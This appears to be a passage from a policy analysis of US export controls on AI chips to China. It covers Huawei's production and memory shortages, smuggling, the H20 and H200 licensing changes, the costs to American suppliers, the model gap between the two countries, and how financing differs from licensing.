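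The gap is smaller for work that depends on moving data in and out of memory, which includes much of running a chatbot. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips made with Chinese memory to reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth in 2028, compared with about 1 percent of its total arithmetic capacity. If Huawei sells the 950DT for around $20,000, it may match Nvidia's B300 on bandwidth per dollar.

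Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in nearly every leading AI chip. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 1.5 million chips divide up roughly as follows:

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
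| --- | --- |
| Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled or previously smuggled foreign stacks | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled foreign stacks | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore rely on foreign memory, and half use memory that suits only some kinds of work. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

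A longer-lasting problem is that US rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. As a result, SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can for Nvidia's next generation. Huawei plans to compensate by connecting more chips, with 8,192 in each system compared with 72 in a current Nvidia rack, but distant chips in such a system have to share congested connections.

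Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. It has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimated cost is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly $33,000 for the planned data centre in Abu Dhabi, if the Abu Dhabi site's 500,000 or so chips are about as fast as B200s.

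Chinese plans are much larger than current production. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, also in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The government's target for 2030 would equal about 10 million H100s if it refers to dense 16-bit arithmetic. The target is not absurd, since Epoch AI's optimistic scenario has Huawei making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. But it depends on China expanding its capacity for this kind of memory 18-fold in four years.

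### Whether the controls built Huawei's chip business

US chip controls did not start China's chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that Chinese companies were developing their own chips years before the AI boom. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019, before the controls of October 2022, though the US had already blacklisted Huawei by then.

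The controls could still have sped things up by sending Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep training on Western chips when they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. More recently, the food-delivery company Meituan has claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

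Each difficult training run also helps Huawei find and fix faults in its software. Developers with plenty of Nvidia chips would have little reason to attempt such runs, so this is probably the clearest way the controls help a rival industry.

Other US controls work in the opposite direction, because limits on memory and chipmaking machines reduce what Huawei can make, however many customers it has. Those limits seem to have mattered more in 2025 and 2026, when Huawei was short of memory rather than buyers. Extra orders would have lengthened its waiting list and perhaps raised its prices, without producing many more chips. The profits may pay for more capacity later, so extra orders could matter more in 2030.

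Beijing's policy makes it hard to say how much of the demand for Huawei's chips is due to US controls. Beijing was willing to keep Chinese companies from buying the H20 and H200, so it might have steered customers to Huawei even without the controls, though they gave it a strong argument for doing so.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Late in 2026, commentators put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at up to nine months. Parekh describes the US lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Both wrote within two weeks of the November rule, too soon for a developer to have trained a new model, so the nine-month figure is partly a forecast of the new restrictions' effect.

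US and Chinese models look closer on test scores. *US vs China*, which cites Stanford's AI Index and a leaderboard where users vote on answers, puts the gap at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in 2023. But the older figures match Stanford's results on exam-style tests of knowledge and programming rather than user votes, so the comparison makes the change look more precise than it is. A model with a small lead in user votes can also have a large lead on long, difficult tasks that few voters try.

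Chinese developers blame a shortage of chips for some of the gap. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing to train it. A month later, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company a 20 percent chance or less of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. These companies want to persuade officials that they need chips, but they also want to impress investors, so their admissions of weakness carry some weight.

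A large shortage of computing is compatible with a fairly small delay because AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If everyone benefits from these gains, a developer with less computing reaches the same level after

delay in years = ln(computing gap) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

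A developer with a sixth of its rival's computing would lag by about 20 months if efficiency triples each year, and by about 5 months if it improves 60-fold each year. A nine-month lag falls between these estimates, so it is very weak evidence of whether the computing gap is large. A nation's total chips are also a poor guide to how many a single developer uses for training.

Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of American models, a method known as distillation. Because the American company has already done much of the experimentation, the follower needs less computing to get a similar result. According to Parekh, US labs moved to block this in November 2026, the same month that Washington acted against smuggling and overseas rentals. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be very hard to tell how much of that is due to chips.

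Some of the best Chinese models are also poor evidence that China can do without American chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that BIS was studying China's legal rental of Nvidia chips abroad after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. A strong model trained on rented Nvidia chips would suggest a gap in the rules, but not that the chips were unnecessary.

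### The H20 halt and the H200 opening

Sudden policy changes, such as the US halt to H20 sales between April and July 2025, allow a comparison of what happened before and after. By the time of the halt, China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. That is an average of about 44,000 H100-equivalents a quarter over roughly five quarters.

The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips were sold in China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, with the computing power of 44,000 H100s because more than half were newer, faster B200s. On these figures, the black-market trade was as large as the legal sales the US had stopped.

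At most part of the smuggling was a response to the halt in H20 exports, because smugglers had been selling chips since at least 2024 and the B200 had only recently become available. Comparing the chips' computing power also doesn't establish that smuggling replaced the H20, since many buyers wanted the H20's memory bandwidth for running models. Epoch AI believes that the halt increased the incentive to smuggle and that black-market demand fell when the US lifted it, but does not know whether demand recovered once China blocked legal imports.

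The effect on Nvidia is easier to see. Its H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025, and it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. It sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. Revenue from data-centre computing fell 1 percent from the previous quarter, to $33.8 billion, but was still 50 percent higher than a year earlier. If H20 sales had held steady and nothing else had changed, this revenue would have grown by about 11 percent from the previous quarter.

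Because of Beijing's limits, neither the July reversal nor the H200 opening of January 2026 showed how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a change like the H200 opening would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This 6.7-fold reduction is the speed of an H200 divided by that of an H20. It reflects the best chip a Chinese company could apply to buy, but the number of chips the company received depended on the US and Chinese governments.

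*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October were equivalent to perhaps 96,000 H200s, and a reported 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. If all the waiting chips had been delivered, they would have been a fifth of the number in the warning but would still have equalled two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

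H200 server prices tripled in mainland China, which suggests that many Chinese buyers would buy American chips if Beijing let them. Hart, by contrast, describes Chinese buyers as avoiding these chips even when licences exist.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

Economists have better data on the companies that lose customers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other suppliers. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including those not under controls. Their shares underperformed, which reduced their combined market value by $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The researchers found no evidence that supply chains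 moved back to the US or to friendly countries.

That study covers many kinds of technology, and AI chips in 2026 were an unusual product. According to CNAS (2026), chip production limits how fast AI computing can grow. While that lasts, a closed market costs a chipmaker little beyond redesigning products and writing off stock. Nvidia kept growing despite the H20 halt, which is more consistent with this explanation than with the study's average result for all suppliers. The loss could become much more serious if supply catches up with demand, or if Huawei uses its protected home market to become a competitor elsewhere.

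A similar study of Chinese AI developers would be harder to design. The rules affected all of them at once, so there is no obvious comparison group, and the companies that suffered most have good reason to hide where they got their chips.

### Rival measures of success

People who think the controls work usually point to computing power. The US is well ahead on this measure, and Epoch AI and CFR both expect Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia for years. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the US would still benefit from having far more chips. A country with more computing power can serve more users, run more AI agents and try more experiments, even if its best model is only slightly better. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic,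 according to Epoch AI, though lower prices and weaker demand for paid software may explain some of the difference.

Critics of the controls point to how close Chinese models are to American ones and to the growth of Chinese chipmaking. The Huawei executive quoted by Geopolitechs said that Chinese firms had largely overcome the US curbs and that China's models rivalled America's. This fairly describes some released models, but it is very hard to accept for chips, because Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

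The computing gap is a more direct measure than the gap between models, since the controls affect models only by restricting chips. But the controls didn't cause the whole gap. *US vs China* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China. Those figures leave out much of the spending by Chinese state bodies and large companies, but American companies would probably have bought many more chips than Chinese companies under any rules.

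Black-market prices are better evidence that the US rules prevent purchases. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their normal price. Buyers would not pay that premium if they could get enough chips legally, or if a lack of money or interest were holding them back. Some of the premium in 2025 and 2026 reflects Beijing's restrictions, but smugglers were already charging it in 2024, when the US rules were the main obstacle.

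How much computing Chinese firms will have depends at least as much on Chinese factories as on US policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* models the ratio of US computing to that of Chinese firms in 2030, including the computing those firms rent.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rentals to China through large American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
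| Strict limits on rentals and smuggling, with no H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

Stricter controls make a very large difference if China's production grows slowly, and a modest one if it grows quickly. But if stricter controls also push China to expand production faster, the gap may be 5 times under either looser or stricter controls. The scenarios don't show how likely this is, though the shortage of memory and chipmaking machines suggests it is unlikely before the late 2020s. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to widen the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times, so the argument for controls is strongest for people who think the next year or two of AI progress will be decisive.

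### Separating financing from licensing

None of these datasets separates the effect of financing from the effect of licensing. Epoch AI compiles its count of chip owners from sales and press reports, which rarely show whether the buyer paid cash, borrowed or leased. Customs records are even less helpful because a server's declared value is the same however the buyer pays for it.

Germany, Japan and France could import advanced AI chips almost freely, yet Epoch AI describes their share of AI clusters as marginal. Licensing cannot explain that. These countries lack companies with the money and customers of Amazon or Microsoft, and they may also have had less electricity available or a lower place in Nvidia's queue. Permission to buy is therefore far from enough, and better financing might have brought them more chips. Chinese buyers, by contrast, can pay well above the normal price and still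 struggle to get chips.

The five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 to 71 percent, which also suggests that cash-rich buyers had an advantage before Nvidia began guaranteeing neoclouds' revenue in mid-2026. But Google and Amazon design many of their own chips, and all five may have had better access to Nvidia's chips, so the trend does not measure how much credit mattered.

The November 2026 rule changed both licensing and financing. Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Nvidia had also reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Any of these decisions could account for the $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business that AIAIAI.FYI reported. The banks' response fits the New York Fed study, in which bank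 borrowing also fell after export controls as lenders became less willing to finance the affected business.

To estimate the effect of financing alone, researchers would need lenders to change their terms while the licence rules and the supply of chips stayed the same. Data centres in Western Europe that serve only local customers would be a good place to look, because most of them needed no licence before or after November. If Nvidia guarantees some of their operators and refuses similar ones, comparing their orders over the following year could show how many extra chips the guarantees brought. The comparison would reveal much less about whether a lender could keep chips away from a Chinese developer, because none of those operators would be serving one.
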